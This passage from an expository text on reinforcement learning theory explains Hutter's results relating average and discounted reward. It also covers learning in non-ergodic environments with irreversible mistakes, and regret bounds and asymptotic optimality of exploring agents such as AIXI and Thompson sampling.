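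| Reward sequence | Average | Geometric V_k | Quadratic V_k | Near-harmonic V_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1/2 | No limit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | No limit (0 to 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | No limit (1/3 to 2/3) | No limit (0 to 1) | No limit (1/3 to 2/3) | 1/2 |

Either limit can therefore exist without the other. But wherever both exist in the table, they are equal.

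### When the average settles the discounted value

Hutter's theorems require a monotone discount, in which no step has a larger weight than the step before it. If kγ_k/Γ_k also stays bounded, the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to k. In that case, if the average U_m tends to a number α, V_k does too.

Intuitively, an average can converge only if each new run is short compared with the time before it. A horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age will then cover more and more runs, and V_k averages over them.

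To prove this, Hutter rewrites the discounted value in terms of averages. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_(j+1) be the drop in weight after step j. The weight γ_i is the sum of all later drops δ_i + δ_(i+1) + …, so we can picture the falling weights as a stack of flat layers, each of which starts at step k and ends at some step j. Within a layer, all rewards count equally, and their sum is jU_j − (k − 1)U_(k−1). Adding up the layers gives

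V_k = (1/Γ_k) Σ δ_j [jU_j − (k − 1)U_(k−1)], where j runs from k to infinity.

If all averages from step k − 1 onward are within ε of α, it follows that V_k differs from α by at most

(1 + 2(k − 1)γ_k/Γ_k) ε.

Under quadratic discounting, the factor in front of ε is below 3 at every age, so V_k converges when the average does. Under geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, the factor is about 201 at step 10,000 and grows without limit, so a small error in the averages does not guarantee a small error in V_k.

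The second case has real counterexamples. Take γ = 0.99 and a reward sequence that is zero except for blocks of 69 ones starting at steps 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on. The average tends to 0 because the ones become increasingly rare. But V_k is just over 1/2 at the start of each block, since the first 69 steps carry about half of the weight, and close to 0 right after the block, so V_k does not converge. Hutter constructs a similar sequence for every monotone discount that fails the condition, so no weaker condition would suffice.

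### When the discounted value settles the average

The converse needs nearly the opposite condition, that Γ_k/(kγ_k) stays bounded, which means the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to k. Under this condition, if V_k tends to α, the average does too.

For geometric discounting, there is a short argument. The recursion for V_k can be solved for the reward:

r_k = (V_k − γV_(k+1)) / (1 − γ).

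If V_k tends to α, the right-hand side also tends to α, so the rewards converge to α, and so does their average. The geometric V_k therefore rarely has a limit, since it has one only if the rewards converge. When the rewards are random, the same argument applies to their expected values. For example, the expected reward of the machine that breaks down and gets repaired tends to 0.75, and so do U_m and the expected V_k for any γ.

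With a growing horizon, V_k can converge while the rewards keep fluctuating, so the proof has to work with sums. The recursion gives r_j = (Γ_jV_j − Γ_(j+1)V_(j+1))/γ_j in general. Hutter's calculation amounts to adding this up from step k to step m and collecting the terms for each V_j. Between the two ends of the sum, the coefficient of V_j is Γ_j(1/γ_j − 1/γ_(j−1)), which can't be negative because the weights never rise. The average reward from k to m is therefore a weighted combination of the discounted values, minus a leftover term for V_(m+1) with the coefficient

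Γ_(m+1) / (γ_m (m − k + 1)).

If m is at least 2k, the condition on the quasi-horizon keeps this coefficient bounded, so the average over the second half of any long stretch is close to α. Applying the same argument to the first half, and repeating this for each remaining first half, covers all but a negligible opening part of the run.

Near-harmonic discounting fails the condition because the leftover coefficient grows like ln m. As with the other theorem, Hutter shows that the condition cannot be weakened. When the quasi-horizon is not bounded by any fixed multiple of k, he constructs a reward sequence with a run of ones from some step k to step 2k, followed by a much longer run of zeros, and repeats this pattern at later values of k. The average reaches at least 1/2 in each run of ones and falls to 1/4 or less before the next, so it has no limit. But if the runs of ones start late enough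 and far enough apart, each run's share of the remaining discount weight tends to 0, and so does V_k.

Quadratic and other power discounts satisfy both conditions. For them, the average has a limit exactly when V_k has one.

### Whenever both limits exist, they are equal

Hutter's main theorem drops the conditions on the horizon. For any monotone discount and any bounded reward sequence, if U_m and V_k both have limits, the limits are equal.

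If the quasi-horizon grows at most linearly, this follows from the result in the last section. If it doesn't, there are infinitely many steps k at which kγ_k/Γ_k is small. At these steps, the bound on the difference between V_k and α still holds with a small factor, so V_k approaches α, the limit of the average, along these steps. Since V_k has a limit by assumption, that limit must also be α. This argument also covers discounts whose horizon alternates between growing faster and slower than linearly, where neither of the other theorems applies.

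Monotonicity is essential. Take the alternating sequence again and give weight only to the even steps, where the reward is 0. Then V_k is 0 for every k, although the average is 1/2. A less artificial example uses the weights

γ_k = (2 + cos(π√(2k))) / k²,

which change by a smaller and smaller proportion from one step to the next. They rise and fall in ever longer waves, and in the sequence with runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … the waves stay in time with the runs, so that the ones always fall where the weights are low. The discounted value tends to 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, instead of 1/2. (Hutter prints the limit as 1/2 − 1/π, but the weights he gives lead to the smaller correction.) An agent with such weights is not impatient in any ordinary sense. It would care more about some future periods than about the ones before them.

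### Equal limits, different choices

The theorem requires no assumption about ergodicity or observability, but it does not make the choice between the measures unimportant. For a single reward sequence, it compares the average reward with the limit of the discounted value V_k as the starting step k increases. An agent, however, chooses its policy by the value at the time of choosing, starting with V_1. Both the average and the limit of V_k ignore the rewards from any finite initial period, including the period of the agent's early decisions, and this is part of the reason they agree.

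The delivery robot example of Baumann and colleagues shows how much this matters. Here we spread each trip's points evenly over its steps so that V_k doesn't rise and fall within the trip. The safe route then earns 4 points per step. The direct route carries a 1% risk per trip, and a working robot can expect 8.91 points per step on it.

Under quadratic discounting, consider a robot of age k that decides whether to make one more direct trip before switching to the safe route for good. Over ten steps it gains 89.1 − 40 = 49.1 points. In return, it accepts a 1% risk of losing 4 points per step for the rest of time. Relative to the current weight, the rest of time is worth about k steps, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 4 × k = 0.04k points. The two are equal at

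k = 49.1/0.04 ≈ 1,228.

The robot takes the direct route for its first 123 trips and the safe route after that. It survives all 123 direct trips with probability 0.99^123 ≈ 0.29, so the crowd destroys about 71% of such robots before they switch to the safe route.

| Policy | Which measure selects it | Average reward | Limit of V_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Average reward; geometric with γ above about 0.9992 | 4 | 4 |
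| Direct for 123 trips, then safe | Quadratic | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Always direct | Geometric with γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns contain expected values at the start, so 1.16 is 4 points per step times the 29% chance of survival. The two columns agree in every row, as the theorem implies, and the limit of V_k is the same for every monotone discount. Yet each measure selects a different policy, and the average rewards of these policies range from 4 down to 0. For always going direct, the quadratic V_1 is about 8.9, compared with 4 for always going safe. The first trip carries ten elevenths of the total weight, so all later losses fall within the remaining eleventh.

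The age of 1,228 steps is close to the quasi-horizon at which the geometric robot turned cautious, since 1/(1 − γ) is about 1,240 steps at γ ≈ 0.9992. Both robots become cautious about the crowd only when their quasi-horizon is roughly this long. A geometric discounter with a large enough γ has such a quasi-horizon from the first step, whereas a quadratic discounter's quasi-horizon grows with its age and takes about that many steps to reach this length.

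Another line of work does compare the best achievable values, but as the agent becomes more patient (γ approaches 1) rather than as time passes. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) derives a result by Lehrer and Sorin for problems with bounded rewards. The best average over m steps converges uniformly over all starting states as m grows if and only if the best geometric value does so as γ approaches 1, and the two limits are then equal. Uniformly means that the same m, or the same γ, is large enough for every starting state.

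Even when the best average and discounted values approach the same limit, this doesn't determine which policy is best. For the agent that earns (k − 1)/k per step after flipping a switch at step k, both values tend to 1, but the policies that achieve them flip the switch later and later, and in the limit never flip it.

Quadratic discounting prevents the endless delay, but the agent now switches too early because, like the robot, it makes its permanent choice when its horizon is shortest. At the start, switching at step k has a value of (k − 1)/(k(k + 1)), which is largest at steps 2 and 3. The agent therefore switches at one of these steps and earns 1/2 or 2/3 per step forever, although waiting for a hundred steps would have given it 0.99 per step.

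### The case for quadratic discounting

Hutter still recommends quadratic discounting because it puts the agent on the boundary between his two theorems, where either both the average and the discounted value converge or neither does. The agent also becomes steadily more farsighted without revising its plans. Raising γ as a geometric agent gets older would also lengthen its horizon, but it would make the agent revise its plans. Hutter adds that people seem to behave similarly, since someone k years old rarely plans for more than about the next k years.

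A growing horizon also helps an agent learn. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, the policy with the highest expected geometric value can settle permanently on a worse machine, however close γ is to 1. Finding the better machine means giving up reward now, and the benefit beyond the horizon hardly counts. Hutter's 2002 paper shows that in ergodic MDPs, learners can approach the best discounted value if the ratio of successive weights tends to 1, as it does for 1/k². An old enough agent can then explore for a long time while using up only a tiny share of its remaining weight. Under geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, exploring for 69 steps always uses up half of the remaining weight.

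Later work on general environments has partly followed him. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which tests several discounts in a planning agent that knows its environment, describes time-consistent discounting with a growing horizon as effective. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also uses calendar weights, but separates discounts with a bounded horizon from those with a growing one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results only to calendar weights that fall faster than geometric ones. This restriction keeps the horizon bounded and rules out quadratic weights. Outside ergodic MDPs, an agent with a growing horizon can lose its learning guarantees.

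Hutter's last argument is that quadratic discounting, unlike a lifetime m or a factor γ, needs no artificial time scale. This holds in the sense that if we split each of the robot's steps into ten shorter ones, it still turns cautious at the same moment in real time, after ten times as many steps. A robot that discounts geometrically with the same γ per step would look only a tenth as far ahead in real time.

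Because the robot has no time scale, however, it can't be careful enough about any particular danger of permanent loss. Suppose the crowd destroys it on a small fraction p of direct trips. The quadratic robot turns cautious at an age of about 12.5/p steps, after 1.25/p direct trips, and its chance of surviving them is about e^(−1.25), or 29%. If the risk is one in a million per trip instead of one in a hundred, the robot waits ten thousand times longer before it takes the safe route, and the crowd still destroys about 71% of the robots.

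A power discount with a smaller exponent lowers this share. With weights of k^(−1.1), the robot turns cautious at a tenth of the age, and the crowd destroys about 12%. We could also start the robot's clock at 1,300 instead of 1, so that it is cautious about the original 1% risk from its first trip. But we would have to know roughly how dangerous the crowd is to pick that number, just as we would to choose γ.

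## Can an agent learn to reach the best average reward if mistakes may be permanent?

Suppose an agent goes left or right on its first step, and this choice fixes all its later rewards. In environment L, going left leads to a reward of 1 on every step, and going right leads to 0 on every step. In environment R, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't find out which environment it is in before it chooses.

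The best average reward is 1 in both environments. If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected average reward is q in L and 1 − q in R. The best choice is q = 1 in L and q = 0 in R, so no policy is best in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "Heaven or Hell". An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

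A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if it reaches the best possible average reward in every one of them. "Go left" is self-optimizing for L alone and "go right" for R alone, but no policy is self-optimizing for both. Whether an agent can learn therefore depends on which environments it must distinguish and what it can find out before taking an irreversible step.

### What a Bayesian learner can achieve

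In his 2002 paper on Bayes mixtures, Hutter gives each environment in a countable class a positive weight, which we can read as its prior probability. The Bayes-mixture policy maximizes the expected reward over m steps, using these weights to average over the environments. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for the class, the Bayes-mixture policy is too.

The proof compares losses, where a policy's loss in an environment is how far its reward per step falls short of the best possible there. Suppose some policy has a weighted average loss of Δ over the class. The Bayes-mixture policy has the lowest weighted average loss of all policies, so its own is at most Δ. If the true environment has weight w, the loss there contributes w times itself to this average, so it can't be larger than Δ/w. For example, with w = 1/100 and Δ = 0.0001, the Bayes-mixture policy loses at most 0.01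 per step. If Δ tends to 0 as m grows, so does this bound.

Ergodic MDPs meet the condition, because the learner that acts at random for a while and then follows its estimates is self-optimizing for them. The pair L and R does not meet it. With weights of 0.6 for L and 0.4 for R, the Bayes-mixture policy goes left, so it never receives any reward in R. Hutter also proved that this policy is Pareto-optimal in every class, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But every policy is Pareto-optimal for L and R, since raising q helps in L exactly as much as it hurts in R.

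Hutter's result for average reward uses a separate policy for each lifetime m, which matters when choices are permanent. In the two-door example, "prize on the left" and "prize on the right" can be treated as two environments, and each listen identifies the rewarding door with probability 0.85. An agent with 1,000 steps to live can listen until one door leads by four reports and expect an average reward of about 0.993. With a million steps, it can listen until the lead is eight and expect 0.99999. As the lifetime grows, the policies approach the best average in both environments, even though the agent can never leave the door it chooses. As before, a single policy for an endless life can't achieve this. Longer lifetimes don't help in L and R, because the agent gets no evidence before it commits.

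### Recoverable and value-stable environments

Hutter's theorem doesn't establish which classes of environments have a self-optimizing policy. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) looked for conditions that guarantee one. What happens next in their environments may depend on the whole history, and the environments need not have finitely many states. Ryabko and Hutter measure the average reward along a single run and require that some policy reach the best average with probability 1.

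Their weaker condition uses the upper limit of the average, the highest level that the running average keeps approaching. The upper limit is 2/3 in the sequence with runs of doubling length, where the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3. An environment is recoverable if, after any possible history, some policy still reaches the best upper limit with probability 1. L is not recoverable, because an agent that goes right can never earn anything again.

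Recovery may take arbitrarily long under this definition. To limit it, Ryabko and Hutter compare two people. Person B acts optimally from the start, while person A does anything at all for k steps, then learns what the environment is and acts optimally from there. Over the next n steps, A may earn less than B because A has to get back to a good position. In a value-stable environment, A's shortfall over these n steps is at most

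d(k) + εn,

where d(k)/k tends to 0 as k grows, and ε is an arbitrarily small margin for chance fluctuations. The bound may fail with a small probability, but these probabilities must have a finite sum over all n, and they must not depend on what happened in the first k steps. A doesn't have to win back the reward lost during those k steps.

If an agent loses √k units of reward while recovering from k bad steps, the environment can still be value-stable, because the agent loses only another thousand units while recovering from a million bad steps. If it loses k/10 units, the environment is not value-stable. In the stay-or-go example, one "go" is enough to recover, however long the agent has stayed in B. Ryabko and Hutter prove that every finite ergodic MDP is value-stable. They also prove it for finite POMDPs in which some policy keeps visiting every hidden state, provided that every possible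 reward can occur in every state under every action.

Their main theorem is that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. This time a single policy works for an endless run, and the agent doesn't need to know its lifetime.

### How the agent tests its hypotheses

Ryabko and Hutter prove the theorem by constructing such a policy. The proof is easiest to follow for deterministic environments. The agent has a numbered list of environments, and its working hypothesis is the first one that fits its history. It acts optimally for this hypothesis until its average reward is within ε of the best possible value. Then it looks for the first environment on the list with a higher best value and acts as if that one were true. If the rewards fall short, it rejects this alternative and moves on to the next. Otherwise it returns to the working hypothesis, reduces ε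 and repeats the comparison.

The agent can't keep doing this forever with the same two hypotheses. If it keeps reaching the higher value for long enough, its overall average rises above what the working hypothesis allows, so it rejects the working hypothesis. If it stops reaching the higher value, it rejects the alternative. The true environment eventually becomes the working hypothesis and remains so.

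Even then the agent continues to test alternatives, because it can't know that it has found the truth. These tests must not lose too much reward, and value-stability makes this possible. If an alternative were true, an agent that started testing it after k steps could reach its higher reward level with a shortfall of little more than d(k). The agent stops the test if the shortfall grows larger than this. With d(k) = √k, a test that starts after a million steps loses on the order of a thousand units of reward, which hardly affects the average. Value-stability also limits the reward lost in returning to the working hypothesis.

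When the environments are random, a single history rarely refutes any of them. The agent therefore divides the probability of its history under a given environment by the history's probability under the weighted mixture of all environments, and it sets the environment aside if this ratio falls below a threshold. With probability 1, the ratio for the true environment stays above some positive number. The agent lowers the threshold each time it replaces its working hypothesis, so it eventually stops rejecting the true environment.

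If the environments are only recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter prove the weaker result that some policy reaches the best upper limit of average reward in every environment of a countable class. The policy cycles through these environments, acting optimally for each until its average reward is close enough to that environment's best value or the environment has become too improbable. How close is enough gets stricter each time. The policy acts optimally for the true environment infinitely many times, so its average comes arbitrarily close to the best value infinitely often, but it may fall far below in between.

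### When recovery takes as long as the mistake

Ryabko and Hutter show with an example that slow recovery can make learning impossible. An agent has two buttons, a and b, and a always gives a reward of 1. In environment 0, b always gives 0. In environment s, where s is any positive integer, b gives 2 if the agent has pressed a at least s times and its longest unbroken run of b is longer than its total number of presses of a. Otherwise b gives 0.

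The best average reward is 1 in environment 0 and 2 in all the others. In the others, an agent that has pressed *a* too often can still reach an average of 2, but after a thousand presses of *a* it may first need 1,001 unrewarded presses of *b*. Recovery takes about as long as the mistake lasted, so the environments are recoverable but not value-stable.

To succeed in every environment from 1 upwards, the agent has to keep testing b, each time after more presses of a in total. In environment 0 every test fails and leaves the agent with more presses of b than of a, so its average is below 1/2. If it tests b after a million presses of a, for example, it then needs another 98 million presses of a to bring its average back to 0.99, and the next test takes more than 99 million presses of b. The average keeps returning towards 1 if the agent waits long enough between tests, as the theorem for recoverable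 environments allows, but it also keeps falling below 1/2. No policy is therefore self-optimizing for this class.

If we remove environment 0, one of the tests always succeeds eventually, and the agent can then press b forever. The remaining class has a self-optimizing policy although none of its members is value-stable, so value-stability, though sufficient, is not necessary. Ryabko and Hutter left open whether any useful condition is both necessary and sufficient.

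Value-stability is also not sufficient for uncountable classes of environments, which are too large to list. Suppose the agent has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A wrong prediction does no lasting harm, so every such environment is value-stable. But for every deterministic prediction rule, there is a sequence on which it is wrong at every step, so no agent can succeed on all sequences. Ryabko and Hutter point out that a countable class can still include, for example, all computable probability distributions.

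### Getting back to the reward

Some value-stable environments cannot be represented by any finite POMDP. Ryabko and Hutter describe one with an endless row of slot machines, numbered from 0, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability. The agent starts at machine 0. On each step it can play the current machine, move up by one or go back, and moving earns no reward.

If going back always takes the agent to machine 0, the environment is value-stable whatever the probabilities are. There may be no best machine, since the probabilities might rise towards 1 without reaching it. An optimal agent then moves up more and more rarely, and it can move slowly enough to be no further than machine √t at step t. An agent that has wasted a million steps can go back to machine 0 in one step and catch up with the optimal agent in about a thousand more.

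If going back moves the agent down by only one machine, the environment is still recoverable but may not be value-stable. For example, if only machine 0 gives reward, an agent that has moved up a million machines needs a million unrewarded steps to return.

In an ergodic MDP, the agent can get back to every state. Value-stability only requires that it can quickly get back to the same level of reward from wherever it is. If a robot permanently loses an arm but can make its deliveries just as fast with the other one, the loss doesn't prevent it from learning. For the same reason, such an agent has no incentive to avoid permanent damage that its reward doesn't reflect.

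For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case value, which is the best average reward that remains possible after the worst possible history. If an agent can enter either of two rooms but never leave, and the best averages inside are 0.5 and 0.8, the worst-case value is 0.5. They prove that if the agent can always return to this level quickly, a single policy averages at least the worst-case value in every environment of a countable class. The policy aims for the best average still possible after its current history, so it can do well in whichever room it enters, but nothing guides it to the better room. In L, in R and in the delivery robot's city, the worst-case value is 0, so every policy satisfies the guarantee, including one that destroys the robot.

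### Does non-ergodicity rule out machine learning?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) draw a much broader conclusion from non-ergodicity. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can build adequate models of complex systems such as people and their surroundings. Machine learning fits a model to a sample of data, and a good fit guarantees good performance later only if the later data come from the same distribution. They hold that complex systems are non-ergodic and that the later data therefore always come from a different distribution.

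They define an ergodic process as one whose time average equals its ensemble average. But a non-ergodic process may still produce data from one distribution throughout a run. Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and picks one at random to toss forever. The ensemble average is 0.5 and the time average is either 0.9 or 0.1, so the process is non-ergodic. After a hundred tosses, however, a learner can predict the rest with about 90% accuracy. Conversely, a machine that switches between two modes about once in a million steps is ergodic, but a learner that trains on a thousand steps will probably see only one mode.

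Ryabko and Hutter's agent doesn't need an ergodic environment, or even one whose statistics stay the same over time. It also keeps learning while it acts, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns a model that is trained before it is used. The obstacle in L and R is that the agent has to commit itself without evidence, and non-ergodic environments don't always require this.

The theorem doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith either. It assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, and they deny that anyone could obtain the right model to include. The agent could in principle use a list of all computable value-stable environments, but the theorem sets no limit on how long the search would take. Landgrebe and Smith would therefore have to show, separately from non-ergodicity, that usable models can't be obtained. They also believe that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic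 processes without preparation. If so, some physical systems can handle these processes, and the claim that no machine can rests on the further premise that mathematics can't capture what brains do.

### How fast an agent can learn

A self-optimizing policy may take arbitrarily long to become good. Regret measures how much reward an agent loses while it learns. After T steps, it is T times the best average reward, minus the total reward the agent has collected. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to 0.

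Many bounds on regret depend on the diameter D of the MDP. To find it, we take the fastest policy for getting from each state to each other state and calculate its expected number of steps. The largest of these numbers is D. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give a bound for UCRL, an algorithm that acts optimally for the most favourable MDP still consistent with its data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most

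34 D √(Γ S A T ln(3T²)) + 1/3,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and Γ the largest number of states to which a single action can lead.

We can make the mistake in the A → B example harder to undo by letting each attempt to return from B to A succeed only with probability p. The diameter is then 1/p. The agent loses at most 1 per step, so its regret over T steps is at most T, and the bound is informative only when it is below T.

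| Chance of getting back per attempt | Diameter | Steps before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 33 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.2 billion |
| 0 | Infinite | Never |

The bound is for the worst case, so UCRL may learn such a small problem much sooner. But the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the diameter, and when B has no exit, no number of steps is enough. The only remaining bound is then T, which holds even for an agent that never receives any reward.

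The diameter is also infinite if some states are unreachable, even though these do the agent no harm. Fruit and colleagues used a simulated taxi problem in which 100 of the 500 states are combinations of positions and destinations that can never occur. UCRL assigns the highest reward to states it has never seen, so it kept trying to reach them, and its regret grew in proportion to T. *REGAL* (2012) deals with this by replacing the diameter with the span of the bias, the difference between the highest and lowest bias of any state under an optimal policy. The span is finite in every weakly communicating MDP. However, Fruit and colleagues note that the method needs an upper bound on the span in advance, and they found a flaw in the proof for a version that doesn't.

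Their own algorithm, TUCRL, needs no such knowledge. If the agent has often tried an action in some state without reaching an unseen state, TUCRL temporarily assumes that the action can't lead to one. It learned the taxi problem. Its regret bound uses the diameter of only the part of the MDP in which the agent can move around. Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps, although they describe TUCRL as suitable for any finite MDP, including multichain ones.

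Unreachable states still add to regret. In another of their examples, the agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or try to reach a state that gives 1 per step. Each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability, which may be 0. An agent that gives up too soon may miss the better state, but if that state is unreachable, the agent loses reward for as long as it keeps trying. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both find the better state in a reasonable time whenever it is reachable and keep regret to a power of ln T when it isn't. TUCRL keeps trying, and its regret grows roughly like √T.

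For communicating MDPs, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret is K ln T plus smaller terms, where K depends on the MDP. The K ln T term matches the known lower bound, so it can't be improved.

### Learning about traps from outside

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) calls low regret "trivially impossible" in general MDPs, because the agent may get trapped among states with low rewards. The paper therefore gives the learner a simulator. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner needs about (B + H)/ε² samples of each action in each state to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. H is the span of the bias, and B is the longest expected time any policy takes to reach a recurrent class.

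One of their examples shows why B matters. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. A risky action gives 1 per step, but suppose each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The safe action has the higher average reward. H is 0 here, but B is 1,000, and the learner can't tell that the risky action is worse until it sees an accident. After 1,000 samples of the risky action, there is a 37% chance that it has seen no accident, and after 3,000 samples the chance is 5%. With a simulator, the learner can continue after several accidents, but an agent with a single run would never recover from its first.

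The algorithms of Yu and Heidt require knowing which states each action can lead to. This knowledge is enough to identify regions that the agent can explore without leaving them by accident, but it isn't enough to tell which regions give high rewards. L and R, for example, have the same possible transitions and differ only in their rewards, so knowing the transitions doesn't help the agent choose between them.

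Plaut and colleagues list other assumptions that make learning possible, such as periodic resets or advance knowledge of which actions are safe. In their own work, the agent can ask a mentor for help. Some researchers instead use a weaker standard, such as asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent only with what is still possible after its own past actions. By this standard, an agent that goes left in R counts as optimal from the second step on, because everything it can still do earns 0.

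## Can an agent learn to act optimally under discounting without being destroyed?

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of asymptotic optimality for discounted reward. Let V* be the highest discounted value that any policy can still get from the agent's current history, and V the value that the agent's own policy gets from there. Both are normalised, so they lie between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if the gap V* − V tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to 0.

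In environments L and R, the first step fixes all later rewards, so the gap is 0 from the second step on, whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal for this pair, although none is self-optimizing. Lattimore and Hutter note that even an agent that deliberately entered an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal once it was there. They see this as an unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments.

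### Why exploration can't stop

The standard is still hard to meet if the class of environments is large enough. Lattimore and Hutter consider all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate and prove three negative results about deterministic policies.

First, no policy is strongly optimal for this class, whatever the discount, provided a program can compute the weights. Suppose γ = 0.99 and, in one environment, "up" earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0. Any 29 steps in a row carry about a quarter of the weight that remains when they begin, so an agent that goes down for 29 steps falls about 1/8 short of the optimal value. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop doing this. A second environment is the same except that, after the agent has stopped, 29 downs in a row make every later down earn 1. The agent never makes those 29 moves, so its history is the same in both environments.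 Its value in the second is at most 1/2, while going down forever would be worth about 3/4, so it is not strongly optimal there.

The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy selects and 1 for any other. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this very worrying, because the environment has to be about as complex as the policy and adversarial to it. They add that such an environment could arise if the environment is itself a learning agent.

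The third result is that for the quadratic weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.

### What exploration costs

To prove this, suppose that up earns 1/2 and down earns 1/4. Under quadratic discounting, the steps from t to 2t carry half of the remaining weight. Lattimore and Hutter calculate that whenever an agent goes down for this whole period, the running average of its values falls at least 1/64 below the best possible. A weakly optimal agent can't let this happen infinitely often, so after some step it never again goes down all the way from t to 2t.

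We can then change the environment so that going down would give reward 1 forever after the next complete doubling. The agent never gets this reward, and its value stays at most 1/2. An agent that started going down at step t would receive 1/4 for half of the remaining weight and 1 for the other half, which gives 5/8. The gap is therefore at least 1/8 at every later step, and the limit of its average is also at least 1/8.

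How long an agent needs to explore depends on its effective horizon, because an agent that stops exploring sooner may miss a reward that would have made up much of its discounted value. The table shows how long an agent must explore to cover half of its remaining discount weight.

| Weight of step k | At step 100 | At step 10,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^k | 69 steps | 69 steps | 69 steps |
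| e^(−√k)/√k | about 14 | about 139 | about 1,390 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

For the first two discounts, the exploration becomes a negligible part of the agent's life so far, but under quadratic discounting it always lasts as long as the agent has already lived. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a more general version of the result by Lattimore, in which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, so no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under any power discount.

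Hutter recommended quadratic discounting for its growing horizon, but a horizon that grows this fast makes exploration too expensive for weak optimality.

Choosing at random when to explore helps a little. Suppose the agent explores throughout the nth doubling of its age with probability 1/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, the agent explores infinitely often with probability 1, yet the chance that it is exploring at any given time tends to 0. The gap averaged over many runs can then tend to 0, even though it keeps reopening in each run. This is called asymptotic optimality in mean, and it is also possible under quadratic discounting.

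### Agents that keep exploring

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a numbered list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step k, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about ln k steps. The agent explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps, but the bursts keep occurring and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. The first burst of 69 steps comes after more than 10^29 steps, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

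A Bayesian agent does not explore enough. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, maximizes expected discounted reward over a mixture of all computable environments. In 2010 Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly optimal. An example with fewer environments shows why. A safe action always earns 1/2. A second action earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 it earns 0 forever. At γ = 0.9 and with suitable prior weights for the possible steps, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, the probability that it will earn 0 forever rises to 102/103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent keeps taking the safe action, even if the second action earns 1 from step 200 on.

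The prior can also prevent exploration altogether. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "dogmatic prior" that gives high probability to environments in which any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. A Bayesian agent with this prior follows the chosen policy, even if that policy is poor, as long as it expects the policy to bring more than a small amount of reward.

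Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to the Bayesian agent. When it expects to learn enough, it spends a whole effective horizon on the actions it expects to change its beliefs most. It is weakly optimal if this horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

Thompson sampling, an older method from bandit problems, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then picks again. The probability of the true environment never falls to 0, so the agent keeps returning to it, and when the agent acts on a false prediction of higher reward, it finds that the prediction is wrong. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this method is optimal in mean for every countable class that contains the true environment, even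 if the environments are non-ergodic and partially observable. The proof needs no condition on the horizon. They left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, although Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, list it as weakly optimal.

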